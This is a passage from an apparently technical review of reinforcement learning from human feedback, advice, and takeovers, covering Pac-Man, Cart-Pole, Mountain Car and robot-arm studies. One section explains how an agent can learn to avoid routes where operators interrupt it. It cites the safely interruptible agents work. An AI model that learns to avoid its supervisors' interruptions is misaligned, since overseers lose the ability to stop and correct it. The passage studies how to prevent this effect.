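| Cart-Pole | 1 | 0.5 | All four methods did much worse than Q-learning; control sharing never settled on a policy |
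| Cart-Pole | 1 | 0.51 | Reward shaping slightly better than Q-learning |

In Cart-Pole, comments on one step in a hundred helped when they were usually right, but comments on every step did harm when they were right half the time. Cart-Pole has two actions, so a teacher with C = 0.5 is guessing at random, and none of the four methods estimates C. Each comment also moved the two actions 20 points apart at the start of training, in a game that gives one point per step, so the random comments probably decided many of the agent's moves. In Pac-Man, C = 0.55 is well above chance, because a random guess among four moves is right only a quarter of the time.

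The improvement at C = 0.51 is surprisingly large for one extra correct comment in a hundred. Yu and colleagues take it as evidence that trainers need a good understanding of the task. Chance may have contributed, since 20 runs are few for measuring the effect of such a small change in accuracy.

They also report that action biasing and control sharing did far worse than reward shaping and Q augmentation when feedback was more prone to error, which reverses Knox and Stone's ranking. But when a suggestion counted for 100 points instead of 10, even a few mistakes badly impaired reward shaping and Q augmentation.

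In principle, more labels can make up for lower accuracy. Of 100 labels at C = 0.8, 80 are right and 20 wrong, for a net of 60 correct labels. At C = 0.55, the net is 10, and the formula in Advise gives each of those about a seventh as much weight. The less accurate trainer therefore needs roughly 40 times as many labels to provide the same amount of evidence. This holds only if mistakes are independent and the agent knows C.

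Without that knowledge, more input can lower the agent's reward even when most of it is right. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* tested this with a simulated agent that had to clean a table, where a wrong move could end the episode with a penalty. When 75 percent of the advice was right, the agent's reward fell slightly as L rose from 0.25 to 1. This is probably because the agent gets bad advice on a share L × (1 − C) of its steps, which is about 6 percent at L = 0.25 and 25 percent at L = 1. Its chance of getting through ten steps without bad advice therefore falls from 52 to 6 percent.

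In that task, when the agent received advice on a quarter of steps, it did no better with 80 percent accurate advice than it did learning alone, but almost as well with 95 percent accurate advice as with perfect advice. *Explore, Exploit or Listen* (2017), which tested advice in 3D game worlds, reports some benefit from any teacher who is right more than half the time. The minimum useful accuracy therefore depends on how much harm a mistake does and how readily the agent follows advice.

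### Learning which method to use

Because no single method did best everywhere, Yu and colleagues let the agent choose. Their adaptive algorithm keeps a weight w for each method, which estimates the total environment reward the method earns in an episode. All weights start at 0. Before each episode, the algorithm picks method m with a probability proportional to

e^(k × w_m)

where k sets how strongly it favours the method with the highest weight. It uses that method for the whole episode and adds up the environment reward, R.

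Only one method has run, but the algorithm updates all four. At every step it computes how likely each method would have been to take the same action, and it multiplies these probabilities over the episode. Each method's share of the total determines how much it learns from the result:

w_m ← w_m + α × share_m × (R − w_m)

Suppose two methods have weights of 0, and the episode's moves had a probability of 0.03 under the first and 0.01 under the second. Their shares of the credit are 0.75 and 0.25. If the game earned 500 points and α = 0.1, the weights rise to 37.5 and 12.5. The second method gets some credit even though it wasn't used in that game, because it might have produced the same moves.

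Yu and colleagues also tested what happens when all the human input becomes wrong. They added plain Q-learning to the list of methods, then made the four feedback methods give wrong guidance at episode 200. The algorithm detected the change from the falling reward and adapted. Including an option without human input therefore protects the agent from a bad trainer, but only after some episodes of lower reward.

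### Volunteers against a simulated teacher

Ten volunteers then took over from the simulated teacher. After some practice, each completed five runs. The screen showed the percentage of steps on which the volunteer had given input, and the default target was 1 percent. Pressing a key slowed the game down. The right action often stays the same for several steps, so the computer could repeat a volunteer's last suggestion and count one press as feedback on many steps.

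In Pac-Man, the adaptive algorithm again did best, and action biasing and control sharing beat the other two methods. The algorithm chose action biasing far more often than the other methods until the agent had settled on a policy. In Cart-Pole, the individual methods did only slightly better than Q-learning. Yu and colleagues attribute this to mistakes caused by the strain of judging a continuously moving pole.

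The volunteers also did better than the simulated teacher in Pac-Man, although its suggestions came from a policy that always won. Yu and colleagues found that this teacher gave clearly bad feedback in some states. Like the simulated teacher of Cederborg and colleagues, it rejected moves that belonged to other winning strategies. For example, it seldom suggested moving towards the ghost, while people sometimes suggested this to reach the food sooner.

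The explanation is plausible, but Yu and colleagues did not test it by giving the simulated teacher several strategies. The amount of input may also have differed in this comparison, because the simulated teacher advised the agent throughout the first L × N of N episodes (300 games at L = 0.01), while the volunteers chose when to respond. The 50 human runs also came from only ten people.

Other comparisons give mixed results. In *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a human adviser who could advise on enough states came within 5 percent of an ideal simulated adviser in three of five cases, did better in one, and did worse in one. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found only a small gap between agents trained on ratings from eight people and agents trained on simulated ratings.

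In the skill-discovery study, human and simulated labels disagreed 30 percent of the time, but the resulting skills looked similar. The labels differed partly because people often accepted a path that ended just outside the target area, which the simulator rejected. A designer who took the simulator as the standard would set C at 0.7 and treat this leniency as error.

### How much people give when they can choose

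Researchers set how often simulated teachers give advice. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* studied how people give it by having 20 university students help a Q-learning agent in Mountain Car. Ten judged the agent's last action, and ten told it to go left or right next. They had half a second to respond at each step, but could adjust this limit. Each session covered one episode and ended when the student thought the agent had learned or grew tired of helping.

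The advisers gave input on more than twice as many steps in total as the judges. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) reports that the advisers in the trial responded on 47 percent of steps and were right 95 percent of the time, while the judges responded on 27 percent and were right 48 percent of the time. Most students in both groups were content with the time they had spent.

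The difference in accuracy is far too large to be due to chance. The difference in response rate is less certain, with a p-value of 0.11. The study calls it significant only because it set its threshold at 0.1146, the exact p-value of another of its results. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference in the number of steps is still significant, but the difference in response rate is not.

Reaction time probably explains much of the gap in accuracy. In Mountain Car, the best action usually stays the same from one step to the next, so advice that arrives one step late is still right. A late judgement is applied to the next action, which is often different because an untrained agent acts almost at random. The 19 people who trained TAMER agents on the same task had even less time per step, but TAMER assigned their feedback to earlier actions. The 48 percent therefore reflects the interface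 as much as the students' judgement. The 95 percent is probably high for advice in general, because the researchers had explained the best strategy beforehand.

### Asking for feedback or waiting for it

A system can get more feedback by asking for it. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) tested this in virtual reality in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Participants sorted crates in a simulated workshop while a robot carried them, and used a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to rate whether the robot kept enough distance from others. The rating question appeared to 21 participants after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt, while another 23 could open it whenever they wanted. Sessions lasted up to 15 minutes.

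People who were asked for feedback gave it 9.2 times on average, compared with 5.2 times for those who had to volunteer it. The second figure is probably too high because Coroiu and colleagues excluded four participants who gave no feedback. If all four were in the volunteering group, its average would be about 4.5.

The volunteered answers were more informative than the requested ones, matching people's later questionnaire ratings of how safe they had felt much better. Weak evidence suggested that the volunteered answers also tracked how close the robot had come to hitting the participant. The requested answers were 93 percent positive, compared with 78 percent for the volunteered ones.

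The design of the prompt may explain part of this difference. The prompt appeared just as the robot had finished a delivery, which may have encouraged approval. The robots also stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so the distance was always literally "sufficient".

Coroiu and colleagues conclude that asking produced more data without more effort, since they found no credible difference in mental workload or time per answer. With 44 people, however, the workload estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. They also did not train a robot on the answers, so it is unknown whether a robot would learn more from five volunteered answers than from nine requested ones.

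### Using each input more than once

An agent can also get more out of the same number of inputs by using them to train a feedback model, which predicts people's judgements in new states. Zhang, Ji and colleagues trained such a model while people were rating the agent, then used it in place of those people for another ten minutes of training. They held out one in five of the recorded sequences to test the model. They report that ten minutes of human feedback raised success rates by up to 30 percent over reinforcement learning alone. But once people stop giving feedback, nobody corrects the model when the agent reaches situations unlike those the model was trained on.

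Storing advice is simpler. Bignold and colleagues divided Mountain Car into 400 states and had the agent store the recommended action for each one. When the agent returned to a state, it followed the stored recommendation with a probability of 80 percent, which fell by 5 percent each episode. A simulated adviser with the accuracy and response rate of the students gave 134,590 pieces of advice when the agent discarded each one after use, and 255 when it stored them. The agent that stored advice also learned faster.

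The size of that reduction is partly a result of the experiment's design. When the agent had a memory, the adviser never advised twice on the same state, so it could not give more than 400 pieces of advice. When the agent had no memory, the adviser kept advising for the whole run, whether or not the agent still needed help.

Reusing advice also repeats the mistakes in it. At 95 percent accuracy, about 13 of the 255 stored recommendations would be wrong, and an agent that always follows stored advice repeats each mistake every time it returns to that state. When Bignold and colleagues tested such an agent, it did well for a few episodes, but as wrong advice accumulated it could no longer build up enough speed to climb the hill. An agent that relied on stored advice less over time kept improving. When the adviser was right only 47 percent of the time, the agent did better if it discarded the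 advice immediately.

Advice can cover still more states if the person gives it as a rule. In Mountain Car, two rules (go right when moving right, otherwise go left) worked about as well as 254 separate recommendations. In a simulated driving task, two rules replaced 232 recommendations. Bignold and colleagues did not measure how long people take to formulate a rule, but they expect it to require more time and thought than recommending a single action. If they are right, the reduction in human effort is smaller than the reduction in the number of inputs.

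Exact matches are rare in tasks with continuous states, so the method in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* looks for similar states. A neural network summarises the last 16 states as a list of numbers, and the agent compares this summary with those stored alongside earlier advice. It takes the advice from the five closest matches above a similarity threshold and uses the majority vote or, for continuous actions, the average. If the five disagree too much, it ignores their advice.

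In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that learns to walk, this method reused stored advice about 120,000 times. A memory that required exact matches never reused any. An older method that sorted all states into just two groups reused advice more often, about 142,000 times, but its agent improved less in early training. A high reuse count can mean that the agent applies advice where it does not fit.

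With a looser similarity threshold, the Ant agent learned faster at first but then failed to settle on a policy, because it kept averaging in advice that no longer suited the situation. The method also remained sensitive to errors when the adviser's accuracy dropped from 100 to 90 percent. Counting only the advice understates the input in these experiments, because the network had first learned from the actions of a fully trained teacher. According to the paper, this extra training may explain part of the improvement.

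### Where extra input stops helping

Several simulations show diminishing returns. In the table-cleaning task, perfect advice on a quarter of steps helped a great deal, even when the agent followed only a quarter of that advice, which amounts to about 6 percent of all steps. Raising L from 0.25 to 1 added little. In Griffith and colleagues' Pac-Man experiment, ten times as many perfect labels gave Advise less than four times the benefit, though the total benefit was still rising.

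Muraleedharan and J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. Without help, the arm succeeded 61 percent of the time. It always succeeded when a simulated expert helped at every opportunity, and also when it made about half as many requests. Asking at random moments worked as well as asking only when progress stalled, which Muraleedharan and J H attribute to the simplicity of the task. Since every agent that received help reached 100 percent, the task was too easy to show whether additional help has any value.

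These results come from small tasks and from simulated teachers that were accurate and never tired. Yu and colleagues' volunteers had a single target of giving input on 1 percent of steps, and the students in the Mountain Car study chose how much input to give. Neither study assigned people to different amounts of input, so neither can show the point at which more input stops improving the agent.

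## When in training to give human input

The same amount of human input can help a lot or hardly at all, depending on when the agent receives it. A trainer can start with the first episode, wait until the agent has learned something alone, or return at intervals. The trainer must also choose which states to give input in. A trainer with 50 comments, for example, could use them all in the first game of Pac-Man or save them for moments when a ghost is close.

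### Letting a trainer step in at any time

Reducing β by a fixed factor after each episode does not suit a trainer who starts giving feedback halfway through training. With the factor of 0.98 from the 2010 study, β would have fallen below 2 percent of its starting value by episode 200, so the agent would barely react to new feedback.

For live training, Knox and Stone therefore tied β to how recently the trainer had worked on similar situations. Their *eligibility module* covers the state space with overlapping patches. In any state, each patch i has an activation fᵢ between 0 and 1, which is high near the patch's centre and falls with distance. Each patch also has a trace eᵢ, which records recent training there. While training is switched on, every step raises the traces of the active patches:

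eᵢ ← min(1, eᵢ + 0.2 fᵢ)

While training is off, every step multiplies all the traces by a decay factor below 1. The weight in the current state is the average trace, with the most active patches counting most:

β = c × (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The constant c is the highest value β can reach. For action biasing in Mountain Car it was 100.

Suppose there are three patches in a row, and the trainer trains the agent for ten steps in a state with activations of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The traces rise from zero to 1 (the cap), 0.4 and 0. In that state, β is 100 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4), or 88. At the other end of the row, where the activations are 0, 0.2 and 0.8, β is 100 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 8. The feedback model therefore dominates near the state where the agent was just trained, and the agent's own Q-values count for much more elsewhere. If the trainer then switches training off and the decay factor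 is 0.99, β in the first state falls from 88 to about 32 after 100 steps. Eventually the agent relies on environment reward alone.

The gradual rise in β also helps a trainer who arrives late. An agent that obeyed the first few comments completely would abandon everything it had learned from the reward, including the parts the trainer would have praised. Since β starts near zero, the agent at first keeps its earlier behavior, and the trainer can see which parts need correcting.

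### Starting at once or after some practice

Knox and Stone tested the module with action biasing and control sharing. In Mountain Car, the trainer gave feedback either during the agent's first 16 episodes or for 12 episodes after it had learned alone for 20. In Cart Pole, the trainer gave feedback either during the first 12 episodes or for 8 episodes after the agent had learned alone for 25. By the later start, the agent had improved a great deal but still had obvious flaws. One of the authors did all the training, which took about 8 minutes per session in Mountain Car and 15 in Cart Pole. Each session could be used for only one run, so there were only three runs per condition.

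Both techniques collected more reward than SARSA(λ) alone, whenever the trainer started. Even the condition closest to SARSA(λ), control sharing in Cart Pole with a late start, collected almost twice as much. Over the whole run, training from the first episode did better than training later.

Knox and Stone also tested whether a trainer should keep an agent that has already practised alone or start again with a new one. To compare the groups from the start of human training, they dropped the solo episodes from the late group and the same number of episodes from the end of the early group. The late group now did better in three of the four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, although it received fewer episodes of training.

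The two results are compatible. Suppose that in Mountain Car, one agent averages −300 per episode during 20 episodes alone and −103 after a trainer arrives. Another agent has a trainer from the start and averages −150 over its first 20 episodes and −105 after that.

| Comparison | Trainer from the start | Trainer after 20 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 episodes | −106.8 | −110.9 |
| 480 episodes from the start of human training | −106.9 | −103.0 |

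Starting human input early gives better results over the whole run because it avoids 20 very poor episodes. The aligned comparison leaves those episodes out, so it shows only the benefit of the agent's earlier practice. Designers should start early if they can, but if an agent has already trained alone, they should teach it instead of discarding it.

Knox and Stone's claim that the aligned results "conclusively show" the benefit of human training after some learning alone is too strong for an experiment with three runs per condition and a single expert trainer. The late group also had 20 or 25 more episodes of experience at every point of the comparison. Its lead may reflect only that extra practice, and does not establish that human feedback helps more when the agent is already fairly competent.

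### Early, regular and late advice

Yu and colleagues used the small Pac-Man game to compare giving input mainly at the beginning of training, at a regular rate throughout, and mainly at the end. They found early input far more efficient than either alternative, and they advise people to give input as soon as possible, while it can still influence what the agent learns.

Their declining β probably exaggerates the difference. If it applied to all three schedules, a 10-point suggestion counted for nearly 10 points in the first 300 of the 30,000 games, but at most 0.1 points in the last 300. Late advice also reached an agent that had nearly finished learning. Early input would still have some advantage without the declining weight, but how much is unclear from this experiment. The eligibility module avoids underweighting late advice because β rises again whenever training resumes.

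### Spending a fixed budget of advice

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, looked at the choice of states. They gave a simulated teacher, itself a trained reinforcement learning agent, a fixed number of pieces of advice and compared four rules for spending them:

- *Early advising*: advise in every state until the budget runs out.
- *Importance advising*: advise only in states whose importance I(s) reaches a threshold t.
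- *Mistake correcting*: have the learner announce its next action, and advise only if the state is important and the action differs from the teacher's.
- *Predictive advising*: do the same, but predict the learner's action from its past behaviour.

The importance of a state is the gap between the teacher's Q-values for the best and worst actions there:

I(s) = max_a Q(s,a) − min_a Q(s,a)

If Pac-Man's three possible moves in an open corridor are worth 900, 890 and 870 points, I(s) is 30 and a wrong choice matters little. If a ghost is one step away and the moves are worth 900, 880 and 50, I(s) is 850. With a threshold of 200, the teacher gives advice near the ghost but not in the corridor. Under mistake correcting, the teacher also gives no advice near the ghost if the learner already intends to make the best move.

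Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man experiments used a full maze with four ghosts. The teacher had a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, while an agent without help needed 400 to 800 games to learn. There were two kinds of learner. One used 16 simple features and levelled off at about 2,600 points a game, and the other used 7 carefully designed features and reached about 3,800. Each learning curve was an average of at least 30 trials and showed how well the learner played without the teacher.

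When the learner and its teacher both used the simple features, all four rules helped. Mistake correcting and predictive advising did best, with no significant difference between the two, followed by importance advising and then, slightly behind, early advising. When both used the better features, early advising had no significant effect, but the other three rules still sped up learning, mistake correcting most of all.

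The best time to give advice also depended on the learner. With simple features, the best teachers used most of the advice budget within 10 games. With the better features, the best settings spread it over 20 games for importance advising, 60 for predictive advising and 100 for mistake correcting. In a third case, which matters for human trainers of modest skill, a teacher with the simple features could still help a learner with the better ones, but it did best to give its advice quickly, before the learner overtook it.

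Predictive advising depends on how well the teacher can predict the learner's moves. When both used the same features, the teacher correctly predicted 79 percent of moves with the simple features and 86 percent with the better ones. When a teacher with the better features advised a learner with the simple ones, accuracy fell to 61 percent, and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising. In Mountain Car, with an advice budget of 100, accuracy was around 50 percent and choosing when to advise helped less.

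The comparison slightly favours the rules with a threshold, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten values of t for each pair of teacher and learner and reported the best one. Importance advising is the same as early advising at t = 0, so the best of several thresholds could hardly do worse than early advising. The advantage of correcting mistakes is too large to be explained by this selection alone, but a designer who cannot test ten thresholds should expect a smaller benefit from importance alone than the one reported.

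The follow-up *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games* (Taylor, Carboni and colleagues, 2014) tested the rules with less advice and with a worse teacher. It used a duel from the strategy game StarCraft, in which a soldier always loses at close range and so has to shoot the enemy from behind a barrier. The teacher could give 50 pieces of advice. The study also added a rule that spaces the advice out, one piece every few steps. With a good teacher, all the rules beat learning alone. Mistake correcting did significantly better than the others, and early, spaced and importance advising did not differ significantly.

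The poor teacher had trained for 200 episodes instead of 500 and averaged −10.7 points instead of 16.2. Its learners learned that getting killed quickly loses about 15 points, while wandering around until time runs out loses 300. After that, they had much more difficulty learning to win, which was worth about +20. Spaced advice did much worse with this teacher, but early advising still did well. Taylor and colleagues also replaced the gap in I(s) with the variance or the average deviation of the Q-values, but neither made a significant difference.

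These rules all rely on the teacher's Q-values. People don't have Q-values, but an experienced player can often tell when a move matters. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) reports that a teacher's average score does not fully predict the quality of its advice. In the paper's Pac-Man experiments, how much the score varied relative to its average also mattered.

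### The cost of watching for the right moment

A teacher who waits for an important mistake has to watch until one happens, and the advice budget doesn't include this work. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (2016), Amir, Kamar and colleagues measured it by counting the states the teacher had to look at before its advice ran out, again in full-sized Pac-Man with a simulated teacher.

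The learner first played 100 games alone. After another 200 games with mistake correcting, it averaged 3,056 points, compared with 2,688 under the next best rule. But mistake correcting required the teacher to examine about 72,000 states. When the learner decided when to ask, the teacher examined at most about 6,400.

Amir and colleagues then had the learner and the teacher share the decision about when to give advice. The learner calls the teacher when its own Q-values suggest that the state is important. The teacher advises only if the state really is important and the learner is about to make a mistake, and keeps watching until the learner no longer needs help. This method earned about the same reward as constant watching and required attention in 11 percent fewer states, but it spread the teaching over 140 games, compared with 50 or 90 under constant watching (the paper gives both figures).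 It would suit someone who sits in a self-driving car anyway, but not an expert who has come to a laboratory for the day.

The saving was larger when the learner had first practised alone for 300 games. The teacher then examined about 92,000 fewer states than when watching constantly, and the teaching took only 10 games longer. With more experience, the learner's Q-values were a better guide to which states mattered, so it made better requests for advice. But the advice improved its play less, because there was less left to improve.

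### Agents that ask when they are uncertain

Whether an agent benefits from asking for help when it is unsure depends largely on how it measures uncertainty. Under one rule that Amir and colleagues tested, the learner calls the teacher when its Q-values for the available moves are close together. Combined with mistake correcting, this rule did worse than calling at random. Close values often mean that every move is equally good, so the learner kept calling the teacher when its choice of move didn't matter.

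A better measure is how uncertain the agent's estimates are. An agent can train several networks on different samples of its experience and compare their predictions. If one predicts 900 points for a move and another predicts 100, the agent has not seen enough similar situations. If all predict 500 for every move, it has enough experience of the situation, and the choice of move does not matter. In *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020), the agent asked for advice when its uncertainty was high. This worked better than importance advising or advice at random moments in a grid world and in the Atari game Pong.

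Early advising nevertheless remains hard to beat in deep reinforcement learning. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives two reasons why it does well on small budgets. Good early experience that contains rewards gives the network steadier targets to learn from. Following the teacher for many steps in a row also takes the agent to critical states that it would rarely reach alone. The weakness, according to *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020), is that the agent may use up the budget before it reaches the states where it most needs help.

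An untrained network cannot usefully estimate its own uncertainty, so an agent cannot rely on uncertainty to decide when to ask for advice at the start of training. The algorithm in *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses early advising until the agent's network has trained at least once, then selects states by uncertainty.

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) tested both when an agent should ask for advice and how long it should follow it. The agent learned to cross junctions without traffic lights in a driving simulator. It asked for advice when either of two measures rose above a chosen percentile of its recent values: how much the agent's networks disagreed about the situation, or how widely the bad outcomes of its intended action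 varied. The thresholds therefore moved as the agent learned. The expert was a rule-based program that could see all the other vehicles.

Advice for a single step at a time did not help. In fairly dense traffic, the agent crossed successfully 67.3 percent of the time with this advice and 67.0 percent without any. When it followed the expert for five steps and then had to act alone for at least five, success rose to 73.5 percent. Five steps show the agent more of how to get through a junction than a single step of braking does.

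Abouelazm and colleagues also varied the share of training during which the agent could receive advice:

| Share of training with advice | Success in fairly dense traffic | Success in the densest traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| 25% | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| 50% | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| 75% | 64.2% | 47.1% |

Each condition had three training runs, with standard deviations of about 3 to 9 points, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The drop at the 75 percent budget is harder to attribute to chance. After every five steps of advice, the agent acted alone for at least five steps, so it could never follow the expert more than half the time. The larger budget presumably kept advice available until later in training. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive reliance on the expert. In support of this, success with the 75 percent budget recovered to 72.1 and 59.3 percent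 when the agent could drop the advice early if its own action looked better.

In other recent methods, the agent asks for advice only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking. If an agent thinks there is a 30 percent chance that advice will change its action, and that the change would gain 20 points, the advice is worth about 6 points, and the agent should ask only if the penalty is smaller. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) gives the agent an explicit "ask" action. The agent weighs the information it would get against the penalty, while also learning how reliable each adviser is. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (2026) applies a similar idea to a language model as adviser, with a charge for each call and a fixed total budget. The agent predicts what the advice would be worth before each call.

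An agent can ask questions without interrupting the task. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent alternates between training and test episodes, picks out the state where its policy was most uncertain, and asks an expert about that state. It stores the answer and can depart from it if the environment reward suggests that the advice was bad. This would suit human advisers because they would not have to respond within half a second.

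### What early input leaves out

There is a strong case for starting early when the aim is to maximize reward over the whole run, because an untrained agent has the most to gain and every later episode benefits. But early feedback can cover only what the agent does early. If Pac-Man dies after six moves, the trainer can't judge how it plays with one pellet left, and the feedback model has to extrapolate to those states from very different ones. This is less of a problem for advice because a good adviser can lead the agent through the whole game.

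*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) recommends that a robot's operator complete the task for it in the first three to five episodes, then hold back, even when the robot goes badly off course, so that it can explore within safe limits. If the robot fails five episodes in a row, the operator should demonstrate the whole task again. The guideline comes from observing training on real robots, where the timing of interventions noticeably affected the results. Human operators could not follow it strictly.

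Early feedback also goes out of date. The virtual dog experiment of MacGlashan and colleagues showed that people judge an action by what they expect of the learner. Praise for a clumsy first attempt may therefore no longer be deserved a hundred episodes later. If the trainer has left by then, the learner can correct for the outdated praise only through the environment reward, and this may take a long time.

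Sometimes the reward alone does not correct a mistake in the time available. Amir and colleagues trained a Pac-Man agent for 150 games in a maze without power pellets, which let Pac-Man eat ghosts, and then moved it to the normal maze. The agent did not improve on its own because it had learned to give little weight to the features involving power pellets, so it never discovered the value of eating ghosts. With advice, it improved quickly. A trainer who had used the whole advice budget in the first maze could not have helped.

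It therefore makes sense to give most of the input early and save some for when the agent's reward stops rising or its situation changes. How much to save is unknown. The studies that varied the timing most carefully used programs as teachers, which do not get tired and can identify important states from their own Q-values. Knox and Stone's live comparison used a single human trainer.

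## Combining human takeovers with reward

When a person takes over from the agent, they demonstrate an action and signal disapproval of the agent's behaviour. They also change what happens next, so any later reward is partly due to them. A learning rule that ignores this can credit the agent's mistakes with reward that the person helped produce.

### How a rescue can make a mistake look good

Suppose a robot arm has to push a peg into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 when the peg goes in and 0 for every other step, and γ = 0.9. In the first episode the arm tilts the peg. The operator takes over and straightens it, then lets go, and the arm pushes the peg in. If Q-learning replays this episode until the values settle, the table contains:

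| Step | Who acted | Reward | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt the peg | Robot | 0 | 0.81 |
| Straighten it | Person | 0 | 0.9 |
| Push it in | Robot | 1 | 1 |

The arm could have kept the peg upright and gone straight to the push, which is worth 0.9. But it has never tried this, so the stored value is still 0 and tilting looks like the best way to start.

The value of 0.81 is correct only for an arm that can straighten the peg on its own. If the arm succeeds one time in five and otherwise fails, tilting is worth about 0.16. The episode contains no evidence of how often the arm would succeed, because the operator straightened the peg.

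Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, warn operators against repeatedly giving long takeovers that end in success, because these inflate value estimates, especially early in training, and can make learning unstable. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, identify the same problem in a method that learns from recorded returns, where a person's recovery from the robot's mistakes raises the value assigned to those mistakes.

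### Interruptions that teach an agent to avoid its supervisor

An interruption can also lower the value of a good action. Suppose a delivery robot can either enter a corridor or take a detour worth 8 points. Inside the corridor, its best next move is worth 10, but half the time an operator stops the robot there and turns it back, and turning back is worth 4. Entering the corridor earns no immediate reward, and γ = 0.9.

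SARSA's update includes the operator's moves, so it values entering the corridor at 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4) = 6.3. The robot learns to take the detour only because the operator keeps stopping it there. Q-learning's update leaves out the operator's moves and values entering the corridor at 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot keeps using it.

Q-learning is an *off-policy* method, so it can estimate the value of one policy from actions that another policy or a person chose. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong used this property to prove that Q-learning, given enough exploration, does not learn in the long run to avoid or seek interruptions. They also proved that a small change to SARSA gives the same result.

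Off-policy learning reduces the bias only if the data contain the action actually taken. If the log records the robot as driving on when the operator turned it round, Q-learning will also treat driving on as leading back to the start. If the operator always stops the agent at the entrance, the agent also never sees the rest of the corridor, so its value of 10 would be a guess.

Off-policy learning does not fully solve the rescue problem either. In the peg example, Q-learning gave tilting a value of 0.81 because it assumed the arm would choose the operator's straightening move next time.

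Whether an interruption should affect what the robot learns depends on why the person stepped in. If the operator stops the robot because the corridor is full of people, the designer wants the robot to learn to stay out. If the operator only wanted to change the battery, the robot should not learn to avoid the corridor.

### When people step in and how good their corrections are

Every method of learning from takeovers makes assumptions about the people involved. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked some of these assumptions with eight people who were familiar with controlling robots remotely. Each person supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. The 24 runs totalled about 200,000 steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. The researchers also trained a separate agent for each task and used its values for comparison.

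In these runs, people tended to take over after the robot had stopped getting closer to success or had begun to move away from it. The quality of the robot's current action, compared with the best one available, was nearly the same whether or not a takeover followed, but the robot's progress over the preceding steps differed much more. Many simulations instead assume that a person reacts to a bad action as it happens.

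The study's procedure may have strengthened this pattern, since participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. Recent progress was also far from a complete explanation. A rule based on it predicted takeovers better than one based on the current action, but only about one in six of the takeovers it predicted happened.

The corrections were often poor. By the yardstick agent's values, an action during a takeover left the arm with 3.16 times as many steps to the goal as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30 percent of takeovers, the arm ended further from success than it had started. The person's action was better than the robot's in 52 to 70 percent of corrections, depending on the participant.

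These figures probably understate somewhat how well people did. People were measured against a learned agent, which may undervalue a good strategy it seldom used, much as the simulated Pac-Man teachers rejected moves from other winning strategies. Teegavarapu and colleagues found signs of such differences. Their robots often ended up with a different solution from their supervisors', such as grasping an object from the other side.

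### Storing takeovers with other experience

The simplest way to combine takeovers with reward is to treat them as additional experience. Luo, Xu and colleagues do this in HIL-SERL, which keeps two stores of data. The first starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and takeovers are added to it during training. The second records everything that happens during training, including both the takeovers and the robot's own steps. Each store supplies half of every training batch.

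If the first store holds 3,000 steps and the second 10,000, a takeover step appears in training about 4.3 times as often as one of the robot's own steps. When the second store grows to 50,000 steps, the ratio is about 18. The extra weight on human data therefore grows during training, unlike the declining β in Knox and Stone's experiments.

HIL-SERL is an *actor-critic* method. A network called the critic estimates Q-values, and another, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The critic learns from human and robot steps by the same rule, moving Q(s,a) towards

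r + γ Q(s′,a′), with a′ drawn from the robot's current policy

Because a′ is the robot's own choice, the critic estimates value as if the robot, rather than a person, will take the next step. In the peg example, tilting gains value only to the extent that the robot has learned to straighten the peg, or that the critic mistakenly values the robot's clumsy attempts almost as highly as the person's. This error is hard to avoid early in training, when the critic has been trained on few failures from that position.

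In 2024, HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of twelve tasks, including inserting computer memory and fitting a timing belt with two arms. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Robots that only imitated people succeeded 49.7 percent of the time on average and took 1.8 times as long per attempt. On ten of the tasks, these robots were trained with HG-DAgger, which copies demonstrations and corrections without using the reward, and they had a similar amount of human input to HIL-SERL.

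Luo, Xu and colleagues also removed the takeovers and gave the robot 200 initial demonstrations. Success fell from 100 to 48 percent on memory insertion and from 100 to 0 percent on the car dashboard task. On a third task, flipping an object in a pan, success stayed at 100 percent. A pan flip ends too quickly for a person to make a useful correction, so takeovers could help little.

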